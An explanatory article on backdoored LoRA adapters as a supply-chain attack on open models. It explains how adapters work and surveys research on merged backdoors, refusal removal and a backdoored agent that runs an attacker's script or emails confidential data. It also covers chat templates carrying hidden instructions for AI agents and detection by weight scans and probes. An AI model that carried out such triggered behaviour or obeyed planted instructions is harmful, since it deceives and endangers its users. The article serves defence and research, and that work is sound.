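# Malicious LoRA adapters as a supply-chain attack on open models

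## What a shared adapter is and who could tamper with it

A LoRA adapter is a small file of changes to a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a method that a Microsoft team published in 2021 as an alternative to retraining a whole model that takes less computing. People mostly share adapters for open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Someone who wants one of these models to write better code, answer medical questions or speak as a fictional character can train an adapter and publish it on a model-sharing hub such as Hugging Face. Others then download the adapter and apply it to their own copy of the original model, called the base model.

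An attacker can exploit this arrangement by training and publishing an adapter that does its advertised job and also something harmful. This is a supply-chain attack because the harm comes from a component that the victim chose to install.

### How an adapter changes the base model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal signals. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can adjust every entry in every table. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original tables alone and trained a separate correction of a restricted shape. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

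W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the publisher sets far below d and k, and α is a constant that scales the correction. W stays frozen throughout. Training changes only the two thin matrices, and because B starts out as all zeros, a fresh adapter makes no difference to the model until training begins.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix, or about 0.8% as many. An adapter usually has a pair like this for many of the model's matrices, and the file is still small. Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each customised version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide for people who run model servers, gives 50 to 500 MB as typical for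 an adapter and 10 to 100 GB for a full model.

A small adapter file can still have a large effect. The product of B and A is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so all 16.8 million entries can change. The rank limits how varied those changes can be, because A reduces each input to 16 numbers and B uses them to adjust the output. A low rank is often enough. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough, where the full rank was 12,288. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, suspects that people have assumed adapters' small size limits what an attacker can do with them, and reports experiments that contradict this assumption.

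The publisher also chooses which matrices to change. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers that process each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers. By default, Hugging Face's software changes only two of the matrices in each attention layer, though its *LoRA* guide explains how to cover every linear layer in the model. The software can also store complete retrained layers alongside the thin matrices, so an adapter may contain weights that the formula doesn't include.

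### Loading, merging and swapping

An adapter repository needs the adapter's weights and a short configuration file. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide, the loading software reads the base model's name from the configuration file, fetches that model and attaches the adapter to it. The adapter's publisher writes this file, so a user who doesn't check the name also lets the publisher choose the base model.

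The software can keep an attached adapter separate from the base model. For an input x, it computes Wx and the adapter's correction separately, then adds them. The base weights don't change, so the user can turn the adapter off and get the original model back.

Merging means adding the correction to W once and storing the sum, which removes the extra computation at each step. A user who has kept the adapter can subtract it again. Merging can also mean combining several adapters into one, typically as a weighted sum, to collect several skills in a single file. In both cases, the original corrections are no longer stored separately. Someone who receives only a merged model has to compare it with the original base to see what changed.

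Servers can also keep one base model in memory and swap adapters for each request, which takes about 1 to 5 milliseconds according to KServe. vLLM, a program for serving models, can accept new adapters while it is running, but its documentation warns operators not to use this feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Red Hat (2026) explains that anyone who can reach the interface for loading adapters can load, use and unload their own without restarting the server. The tampering then happens on the user's own machine and doesn't involve the hub.

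### Backdoors, triggers and lost refusals

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or topic. A well-made backdoored adapter gives about the same answers as a clean one unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's answer.

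The publisher of an adapter normally can't type into a stranger's chat window, so the trigger has to reach the model another way. It can arrive in text from outsiders. Lelle studied an adapter that screens incoming messages for attempts to hijack an AI system, where anyone who knows the trigger can put it in a message and get past the screen. The trigger can also be something the victim will produce in the normal course of work. Red Hat reproduced a demonstration of this by the security group originsec, with invented data and a dummy email tool. The adapter served an assistant for a pharmaceutical laboratory. When a message contained what looked like confidential drug data, the model sent the data to an outside address and gave the user an ordinary reply. It handled legitimate emails and public questions correctly. Because the trigger was a subject rather than a secret phrase, researchers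 would have set it off by doing their jobs.

An adapter can also do harm without a trigger. Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests, but its effects are stored in the weights, and further changes to the weights can undo them. Many people do this openly. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed. People who download those models know what they are getting, but a shared medical or coding adapter could also remove the refusals without disclosing it. Users can detect this by sending the model a few harmful requests, a test that would not reveal a backdoor that needs a trigger.

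### What the publisher, the hub and the user each control

Lelle sets out the publisher's and the user's positions in some detail. The table adds the hub.

| Party | Controls or can see | Does not control or cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Training data, training method, description, tests before release | The official base weights, the user's software, what users type |
| Hub | File scans, warnings, removal of repositories | The training data, copies held elsewhere |
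| User | The adapter's weights, the base weights, any test input and its output | The training data, the author's intent, the trigger if there is one |

The person who publishes an adapter may not be the one who trained it. *LoRATK*, a 2025 paper discussed below, describes an attacker who downloads popular adapters, combines them with a malicious one and uploads the results. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attacker who tampers with somebody else's adapter without its original training data. An adapter can therefore be compromised even if the original was trained honestly and the altered version scores well at its task.

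Hubs scan uploads for malicious code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code to find. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the site scans every file for malware at each change and warns visitors if it finds one unsafe. It also shows the results of security company JFrog's scanner, which looks for malicious code inside model files. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which concerns adapters for image generators, observes that model-sharing communities generally have no dedicated audit for backdoored adapters. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) points out that a file can keep circulating through mirrors, forks and direct sharing after a hub takes it down.

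Malicious behaviour in an adapter is hard to find, even though the user has all the weights and can run any test. Nobody can tell what an adapter will do by reading its weights, and to expose the behaviour by testing, the user has to guess the trigger the attacker chose. The attacker has also had plenty of time to try the adapter on likely tests before sharing it. Statistical checks on the weights make detection somewhat easier.

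### Why people try strangers' adapters

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that users have more reason to download an adapter from an unknown account than a full model. This answers a long-standing practical objection to backdoor research on language models, that users have little reason to download a stranger's model when Meta, Mistral and others give away well-tested ones. Adapters download quickly, and a user can try several in one sitting. No big developer dominates adapter sharing the way Meta dominates Llama, so a stranger's file is often the only one that offers what the user wants, especially for niche uses like playing a particular fictional character. Many of these users also run their models at home, where no company monitors the outputs.

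On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues inspected the configuration files of Hugging Face adapters for four popular models to show how many used LoRA.

| Base model | Shared adapters | LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-hf | 1,909 | 1,836 (96.2%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 (95.7%) |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 (92.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 (93.9%) |

Their search for "LoRA" across the whole site returned more than 36,000 results. A year later, Lelle wrote that public hubs held hundreds of thousands of adapters. *When LoRA Betrays* reports that a single popular adapter for image generators can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times from the sharing site Civitai.

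These figures show that LoRA is the format people share. They don't measure whether people are less careful with adapters than with full models, which is the claim that matters. Liu and colleagues give good reasons for that claim, but no survey or experiment. The other half of their argument, that hardly anyone downloads a full model from a stranger, is less convincing now than when they made it.

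### Malicious code and the record of real attacks

A "malicious model" can be a download containing code or instructions that attack the user's computer, or a file containing only numbers that make the model behave harmfully. The first kind is old and well documented. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that loading a file in the pickle format, long the default for model weights, can run arbitrary code. The newer safetensors format prevents this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. It doesn't prevent the second kind, because a backdoored adapter is still a valid safetensors file.

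The largest recent search for malicious models concerned the first kind. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, run on 26 November 2026 for the security project Malspark. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. One account had hidden a Windows trojan in the unused space after the weights in two models. Days later it changed their chat templates, the small scripts that format a conversation as input for the model, so that the model's replies would prompt the user to run a command that unpacked the trojan. The other account's three models had chat templates containing hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

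The trained weights had no part in either attack. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the files did nothing by itself; the user had to run the command or have given an agent permission to run commands. Malspark's headline also counts downloads as "victims", and Düzgün concedes that fewer people may have been affected. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one model file still available on Ollama, another distribution service.

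The scan examined templates and stray bytes and would have missed a backdoored adapter, so its low count of five in 3.27 million shouldn't reassure anyone about adapters. The case also suggests that some people will download full models from unknown sources. A new account with no track record drew 1,946 downloads for two such models in about five days, apparently because it advertised them as "uncensored".

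Other incidents follow the same pattern. In May, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described the one closest to an adapter attack. The repository's files had the usual names for LoRA weights, but when loaded, they searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. The malicious code was again in pickle files. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November JFrog found fake models carrying a password stealer, that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and that JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

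News and web searches in early December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone using a backdoored LoRA adapter against real victims. The known examples are research experiments and demonstrations like Red Hat's. Attackers may not have needed one, since malicious code takes effect as soon as somebody runs it, while a backdoor has to wait for its trigger. But a working backdoor would also be hard to notice, because the hub's scanners look for code, the adapter does its job, and a victim who saw a strange answer would probably take it for an ordinary model error.

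## What tampered adapters have been shown to do

Researchers have no confirmed attack to study, so they have built tampered adapters themselves and measured the results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, were among the first to do this for adapters meant for sharing. They trained backdoors into two Llama-2-7B adapters, one for solving maths problems and one for writing code. In one version, a question about a certain company made the model name a different company in its answer. In another, the model gave hostile answers to questions about a politician.

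The brand-name backdoor in the maths adapter worked on 92.5% of the targeted questions, while the clean adapter never produced the name. On MathQA, a set of maths word problems, the tampered adapter's accuracy was 0.2985, against 0.3022 for the clean one and 0.2767 for Llama-2 with no adapter, so the tampered version kept about 85% of a small gain. The success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 questions, too few to make much of a gap of several points. The backdoor about the politician made answers less positive, lowering GPT-3.5's rating of them from 76.21 to 31.79 on a scale from 0 to 100.

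Liu and colleagues then combined each tampered adapter with an untampered version of the other, as a user who wanted both skills might. They also moved each tampered adapter from the original base model to Llama-2-chat, a related model with safety fine-tuning. The table shows the share of targeted questions for which the answer included the brand name.

| Situation | Tampered maths adapter | Tampered code adapter |
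|---|---|---|
| Alone on Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 85% |
| Combined with the other adapter | 80% | 55% |
| Moved to Llama-2-chat | 60% | 15% |

An ordinary second adapter weakened the backdoor without removing it. The paper's text gives 90% for the combined maths adapter, but that figure comes from a different experiment. Adapters trained specifically to counteract a backdoor are a possible defence, discussed below.

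The brand-name backdoor carried over best to Llama-2-chat with the adapter whose skill also carried over. A clean maths adapter raised the chat model's MathQA score from 0.2841 to 0.3065, while a clean code adapter made it slightly worse at coding. Two adapters are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because the skill and the backdoor were both fitted to the original model's weights. If an adapter works on a related model, its backdoor may well work there too.

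### Merging in a backdoor without retraining

Training a backdoor into every adapter separately would take an attacker a lot of work. Liu and colleagues instead trained one adapter that had only the backdoor, then merged it with a clean maths adapter without further training. After merging, the brand name appeared in 90% of targeted answers and the MathQA score was 0.2992. Merging weakened the backdoor that produces hostile answers, which had a positivity score of 51.28 compared with 31.79 when the researchers trained it in directly.

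Some of what happens in a merge is simple algebra. Leaving out the scaling constant, call the task adapter's correction B₁A₁ and the backdoor adapter's B₂A₂. One way to merge them is to add the two corrections:

B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Another is to add the thin matrices first and then multiply, which is the formula in the 2024 paper (with the letters the other way round):

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

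The last two products are called cross terms. For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 3, A₁ = 2, B₂ = 4 and A₂ = 1. Adding the two corrections gives 6 + 4 = 10, but adding the matrices first and then multiplying gives 7 × 3 = 21. The extra 11 comes from the cross terms. In a real adapter, B₁A₂ connects input features relevant to the backdoor with changes meant for maths. Neither training run produced that connection, and it could damage the skill, the backdoor or both.

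Merging two adapters can't create cross terms when they change different layers. If the task adapter changes only attention layers and the backdoor adapter changes only feed-forward layers, at most one of them corrects any given weight matrix, so both formulas give the same answer. The merged file holds the two sets of corrections separately, but they can still affect each other when the model runs, because each layer's output feeds the next.

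*LoRATK*, the larger 2025 study by the same group, also prints the product formula. According to a footnote, however, Liu and colleagues used a merging option that joins the thin matrices end to end. This method adds the corrections exactly, even where both adapters change the same layer.

### Where the backdoor sits

The idea of keeping the two adapters in different layers came from an experiment in the 2024 paper, in which Liu and colleagues deleted parts of the tampered maths adapter to see which ones the backdoor needed. Deleting the feed-forward part cut the brand name's success rate from 92.5% to 35% but left the MathQA score at 0.3045. Deleting any one kind of attention matrix left the success rate between 75% and 95%.

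The results for the backdoor about the politician were less clear. Deleting the feed-forward part raised the positivity score to 68.72, close to the clean adapter's 76.21, but deleting one kind of attention matrix raised it to 63.33. The comparison is also uneven, because deleting the feed-forward part of a Llama adapter removes three matrices from each block, while each attention deletion removed only one.

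The result was much clearer on a newer model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2025, deleting the feed-forward part cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while deleting attention matrices made no difference.

An adapter that changes only attention layers can still carry a backdoor. In the same study, such adapters learned backdoors with success rates of 99.5% or more when the researchers trained the skill and the backdoor together. When training can change both attention and feed-forward layers, the backdoor seems to end up mostly in the feed-forward layers.

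### How much of the advertised skill survives

*LoRATK* argues that a single backdoor adapter can be merged into many popular adapters, and that the merged adapters keep both the backdoor and their original skills. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. Liu and colleagues measured the original skills with eight commonsense tests, a medical exam (MedQA) and a set of short programming problems (MBPP).

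Merging a feed-forward backdoor adapter into commonsense adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average attack success rate of 95.83%. The merged adapters had a commonsense accuracy of 84.82%, compared with 87.53% for the clean adapters and 70.38% for the model with no adapter.

Most of the lost commonsense accuracy came from adapters that change only the query and key attention matrices, a layout that is rare on Hugging Face. In the worst case, one such adapter's accuracy fell from 86.71 to 57.63 after the merge, well below that of Llama with no adapter, and few people would keep using it. The other four layouts in the study averaged about 87.1, within a point of their clean versions. For the kinds of adapter people usually share, the loss was therefore smaller than the overall average.

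The score on MBPP, a coding benchmark, fell from 43.7 to 34.87, a loss of about a fifth, while the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time. A user who ran the benchmark and compared the result with the advertised score would notice the drop, but might miss it after trying only a handful of coding questions. The medical score fell less, from 65.03 to 62.68.

Liu and colleagues also tested a role-play adapter that imitates a television character. Its score fell from 26.79 to 26.16, and the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. They tested only one such character and ran each experiment in the study only once. The claim that tampered adapters remain useful is well supported for common kinds of adapter on commonsense questions, but the evidence for code is weak.

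### Attacks on agents and a dispute over method

Wrong or offensive text is not the only thing a backdoor can produce. Dong, Xue and colleagues, in *The Philosopher’s Stone*, which appeared at a security conference in February 2025, gave a tampered adapter to an agent, a language model that can operate software. The agent used LLaMA-33B and could run commands in a terminal. When a user asked it to install a common program, it downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's address instead. (The researchers used a harmless script.)

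Across 100 rewordings of the request, the agent ran the script 86% of the time in the most effective configuration for the attack. It never issued the attacker's download command in response to unrelated requests. As in Red Hat's demonstration, the victim would trigger the backdoor during ordinary work.

The method was unreliable, though, and two other configurations succeeded only 23% and 28% of the time. Merging also failed completely when Dong and colleagues tried to make an agent send phishing emails, but when they trained the backdoor in directly, the agent produced the attacker's link up to 63% of the time. In a separate test without tools, medical adapters recommended the attacker's chosen drug on more than 92.5% of questions containing the trigger.

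Liu and colleagues question how well Dong's merging method would work across the range of adapters people share. They object that the backdoor adapter was trained on data similar to that used for the adapters it was merged with, all of which were for following general instructions, and that Dong and colleagues tested the merged adapters on general tests but not on specialised skills. They compared their own version of Dong's method with the variant of *LoRATK* they recommend. The table shows how well the adapters performed their original tasks after each merge.

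| Base model | Task | Liu and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Commonsense | 84.73 | 80.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 62.52 | 60.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coding | 33.99 | 27.41 |
| Mistral-7B | Commonsense | 85.65 | 85.46 |
| Mistral-7B | Medical | 57.45 | 57.75 |
| Mistral-7B | Coding | 26.33 | 30.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Medical | 71.46 | 71.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Coding | 53.09 | 38.14 |

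Dong's method clearly outperformed Liu and colleagues' on coding with Mistral and roughly matched it on medical questions with Mistral and Qwen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that how well their own method works depends on the model family. They still call Dong's method too unstable to use at scale, and the coding scores for Llama and Qwen support that claim.

The comparison may not fairly test the method Dong and colleagues published, which includes a training objective that strengthens the link between the trigger and the attacker's response. Liu and colleagues describe their version only as training a backdoor adapter on all the layers and then merging it, without mentioning that objective. If they left it out, the table is better evidence about which layers to use than about Dong's attack.

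Both methods had attack success rates above 96% on the medical and coding tasks across all three models, but below 75% on Mistral's commonsense adapters. These shared results matter more than the dispute to someone deciding whether to install an adapter.

### Losing refusals, with and without a trigger

An adapter can undo safety fine-tuning for every request or only for requests that contain a trigger. The first kind has been studied for longer. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that LoRA training could cheaply undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, but they weren't studying adapters shared between strangers.

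Newer models are vulnerable too. In experiments for their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on data that included some harmful questions with compliant answers. Without any trigger, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 82% to 4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 6% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With adapters trained only on ordinary data, the models refused 95% and 99%, so the harmful examples caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

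The survey also describes a tampered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that complied with 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. Anyone testing the model with harmful requests that lacked the trigger would have found nothing wrong. The same attack was less reliable on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where it worked 56% of the time in one experiment and 4% and 8% in two later ones.

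In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to build an adapter that is good at several tasks but removes the model's safeguards when triggered. Training for a skill and training for an attack can interfere with each other, so their method balances the two. The trigger makes the model open its reply with words of agreement, which makes it more likely to comply. They report a 16.0% improvement in attack success over earlier LoRA attacks and a 16.5% average improvement on the ordinary tasks. These figures are gains over other attacks and don't measure how often this one works.

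Li and colleagues also replicated *LoRATK*, but the result is harder to classify. They merged a feed-forward backdoor adapter with a commonsense adapter and sent Qwen3-4B-Instruct 99 harmful prompts. Its refusal rate fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions dropped by only about one point.

The survey doesn't state whether the harmful prompts contained the trigger. They probably did, because the refusal rates before the merge differed by one prompt between the two sets of triggers, and identical prompts without triggers would normally give identical rates. However, chance could explain so small a difference. The survey also gives no refusal rate for the merged model without a trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a merge can remove refusals and leave a skill almost intact, but not whether the loss would have stayed hidden from a user.

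In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete trigger set off the backdoor that produces insults 4.2% of the time and the one that refuses ordinary requests 3.6% of the time. They don't report this figure for the backdoor that removes refusals.

In the replication, the attack success rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 95–96%, but the model had refused at most 2% of the prompts before the merge, so the backdoor had almost no refusals to remove. That low refusal rate is odd, because the same model refused 82% of harmful requests in the survey's other experiment. The prompts were different, and the commonsense adapter may already have weakened the refusals. Li and colleagues also detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a garbled or useless reply counts as a successful attack.

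### Image generators

Adapters for image generators can also carry backdoors. *When LoRA Betrays* describes an attack called MasqLoRA, which made the model produce the attacker's chosen image with a 99.8% success rate when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaved like a clean one.

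## Checking an adapter before using it

No check finds every tampered adapter. Some checks take only minutes and rule out crude attacks, so it makes sense to run those first and move on to slower ones only if the adapter passes.

### Author, files and layers

If an adapter's author has a long history, uses a real name and describes the training data, the user at least has someone to hold responsible. A high download count is weaker evidence of safety, since the malicious models in the Malspark scan drew many downloads within days.

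Someone may alter an honest author's adapter before it reaches the user. The user can detect this with a file hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one weight changes. If the original author has published the hash, the user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded file. A match shows that the two files are the same, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that the author put in. The same comparison works for the base model, and Lelle assumes that users can verify its weights this way.

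The file format is just as quick to check. Accepting only safetensors files keeps out malicious pickle files, though not backdoors.

The user can also look at which matrices the adapter changes. The configuration file lists them, but the publisher wrote that file, so the names stored with the weights are better evidence. Liu and colleagues found that most adapters use one of a few layouts. Of the 796 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 558 change all the attention and feed-forward matrices, 138 change only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, 93 use one of two other attention-only layouts, and the remaining seven use other layouts.

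Liu and colleagues report that merging a feed-forward backdoor into a query-and-value adapter produces a layout that typically fewer than ten harmless adapters share. Users have reason to suspect a layout this rare, and a hub could reject it and inconvenience hardly anyone. But Liu and colleagues also built a version of the attack that has the most common layout and works about as well, so a common layout is little evidence that an adapter is safe.

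### Rerunning the advertised scores

Running the benchmark its author advertises shows whether an adapter does its job. It can also expose a bad merge, such as the ones that lowered coding adapters' scores by about a fifth.

A good test score is poor evidence that an adapter has no backdoor. Lelle built the message-screening adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, and backdoored some of them to label hostile messages benign when the trigger was present. On 116 ordinary test messages, a clean adapter scored 95.7% and an adapter whose backdoor worked every time scored 94.8%, a difference of one message.

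### Recall, false alarms and AUC

The more compute-intensive checks give each adapter a suspicion score, and the user rejects adapters that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall (the share of malicious adapters flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean adapters flagged).

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores separate malicious adapters from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.00 means every malicious adapter outscores every clean one, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. With 30 malicious and 4 clean adapters there are 120 pairs, so an AUC of 0.925 means the malicious adapter scored higher in 111 of them, counting a tie as half.

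If malicious adapters are rare, most of a scan's flags will be false, even if the scan has high recall. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 adapters are malicious, and that a scan has 85% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, it will flag 8.5 malicious adapters (0.85 × 10) and 99.9 clean ones (0.01 × 9,990), so about 8% of its flags will be correct.

A hub that deleted every adapter the scan flagged would delete about a hundred harmless ones. For someone choosing a single adapter, though, a flag is a good reason to pick another, because it raises the chance that the adapter is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13. A pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 6,600. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real share of malicious adapters.

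Testing a detector on a small number of clean adapters can't establish that its false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms on n clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. A test with no false alarms therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 50 clean adapters this limit is 6%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 adapters with no false alarms.

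### Weight scans

A weight scan computes statistics from the adapter's weights without running the model. It is fast, and the user doesn't have to guess the trigger.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, and that training a simple rule into an adapter concentrates its correction in a few strong patterns. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, and a number called a singular value gives the strength of each. A rank-16 correction has at most 16 singular values above zero. For one layer of the model, the scan computes five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output):

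- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the correction, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the concentration, which is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is each singular value's share of that sum
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

A backdoor should raise the concentration of the adapter's singular values and lower their entropy. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09.

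The resulting 20 numbers go into a logistic regression, a formula that weights them and gives a probability of tampering. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each formula then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

The result is strong, but the test was narrow. With 50 adapters in each group, the true rates of false alarms and misses could each be as high as 6%. The new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as those in the fitting set, so the test doesn't show how the scan would handle an unfamiliar attack. The result also depends heavily on the choice of layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, separation between the two groups was 0.79 at layer 21, which the scan used, and 0.07 at layer 9. The researchers also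 assume that the attacker isn't trying to beat the scan.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to distinguish clean adapters from backdoored ones, instead of choosing the statistics themselves. They multiplied out the correction BA for the attention matrices in every layer and fed the results to the network. These products are the same size whatever the adapter's rank. The team also built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% across various tasks, attacks and base models, and they report that the network also recognised kinds of attack that were not in its training examples.

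Both scans cover only attention layers, which is a serious gap because backdoors often sit in the feed-forward layers. An attacker can merge a feed-forward backdoor into a clean adapter that changes only attention layers, without altering the attention corrections. A scan of those corrections then has the same input for the clean adapter and the tampered one, so it must give the same result for both.

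If the attacker trains the skill and the backdoor together, the attention layers may still contain traces of the backdoor. In Lelle's adapters for the small Qwen model, poisoning increased the average size of the attention corrections by 0.4% to 1.4%, compared with 1.9% to 2.9% for the feed-forward corrections.

Lelle's own weight scan covers both kinds of layer. It measures the size of the correction to each of 196 matrices and takes the standard deviation of those sizes, which is high when some matrices change much more than others. On 34 adapters for the small Qwen model, 4 clean and 30 poisoned, the AUC was 1.00. On 23 adapters for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, 4 clean and 19 poisoned, it fell to 0.65. Changing the random training seed affected the score there more than poisoning did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any clean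 ones.

The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter, including clean ones, at rank 32. Anyone using this scan would need clean adapters with the same base model and rank for comparison.

Even on the small model, where its result was perfect, the scan may be detecting inconsistent labels in the training data rather than backdoors. Lelle also trained three adapters on too little poisoned data to create a working backdoor, and all three scored above every clean adapter. An honest but careless author could also produce inconsistent labels.

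Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the correction was the weakest clue to a malicious adapter, and that its concentration was one of the better ones. Lelle found instead that statistics based on size worked best and that those based on concentration were close to chance. The two groups of adapters differed in base model, task and attack, so both findings may be correct. A user scanning an unfamiliar adapter therefore can't rely on any one signature.

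Attackers can also design adapters to get past weight scans. PEFTGuard labelled every adapter tested in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* as clean, whether or not it was poisoned. Some of the failure may therefore come from a mismatch between these adapters and PEFTGuard's training examples, rather than from the attack's design.

### Behavioural probes

A behavioural probe runs the adapted model on chosen inputs. The simplest version sends the same harmful requests with and without the adapter and compares how often the model refuses. A drop in refusals doesn't prove bad intent, because fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken safety training, as Li and colleagues found.

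Finding a backdoor that needs a trigger takes more work. Lelle put each of 21 phrases in front of hostile messages and recorded how often the adapter labelled the messages benign. Lelle then calculated the average rate across all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. For one adapter with a half-working backdoor, the highest rate was 53% and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 points. The gap for a clean adapter was about 2 points.

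Lelle's main trigger was a citation of a technical document. A real user wouldn't know the trigger, so Lelle removed it from the list of probes but kept five citations of similar documents. The probes still separated all 34 adapters perfectly. When Lelle removed those five too, recall fell to 83% using the gap and 87% using the average, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.93. The missed adapters all had weaker backdoors. Lelle then repeated the probes on other base models and with a different trigger.

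| Base model | Trigger | Did any probes resemble it? | Poisoned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Main | Yes | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Main | No | 25 or 26 of 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Main | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Main | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Different | No | 2 of 3, using the average |

The thresholds from the small Qwen model also worked on the other two models, so the probes carried over better than the weight scan did. But the tests on those two models were small, with only one clean adapter for each.

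The last row is the most worrying for a user. Those backdoors worked on 67% to 90% of hostile messages, yet the gap was useless without related probes, and the clean adapter had a larger gap than two of the three poisoned ones. The 83–87% recall from the main experiment is therefore not a safe estimate for an arbitrary trigger.

Users also can't easily know which probes will resemble a trigger. The small Qwen model reacted to one rare word in the main trigger, so citations of other organisations' documents seldom set it off. Llama, trained on the same data, reacted to a common word. A nonsense phrase that only began with the same letters worked 85% to 90% of the time. Lelle can't explain why the two models reacted to different words, so users can't predict what a model will react to and can do no better than try a varied list of probes.

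The claim of zero false alarms in the main experiment rests on four clean adapters, and Lelle set the threshold at the highest of their scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of outscoring the other four and triggering a false alarm. Something similar happened in the experiment with the different trigger, where a clean adapter tested on a somewhat longer list of probes had a gap of 0.031, above the main experiment's threshold of 0.025.

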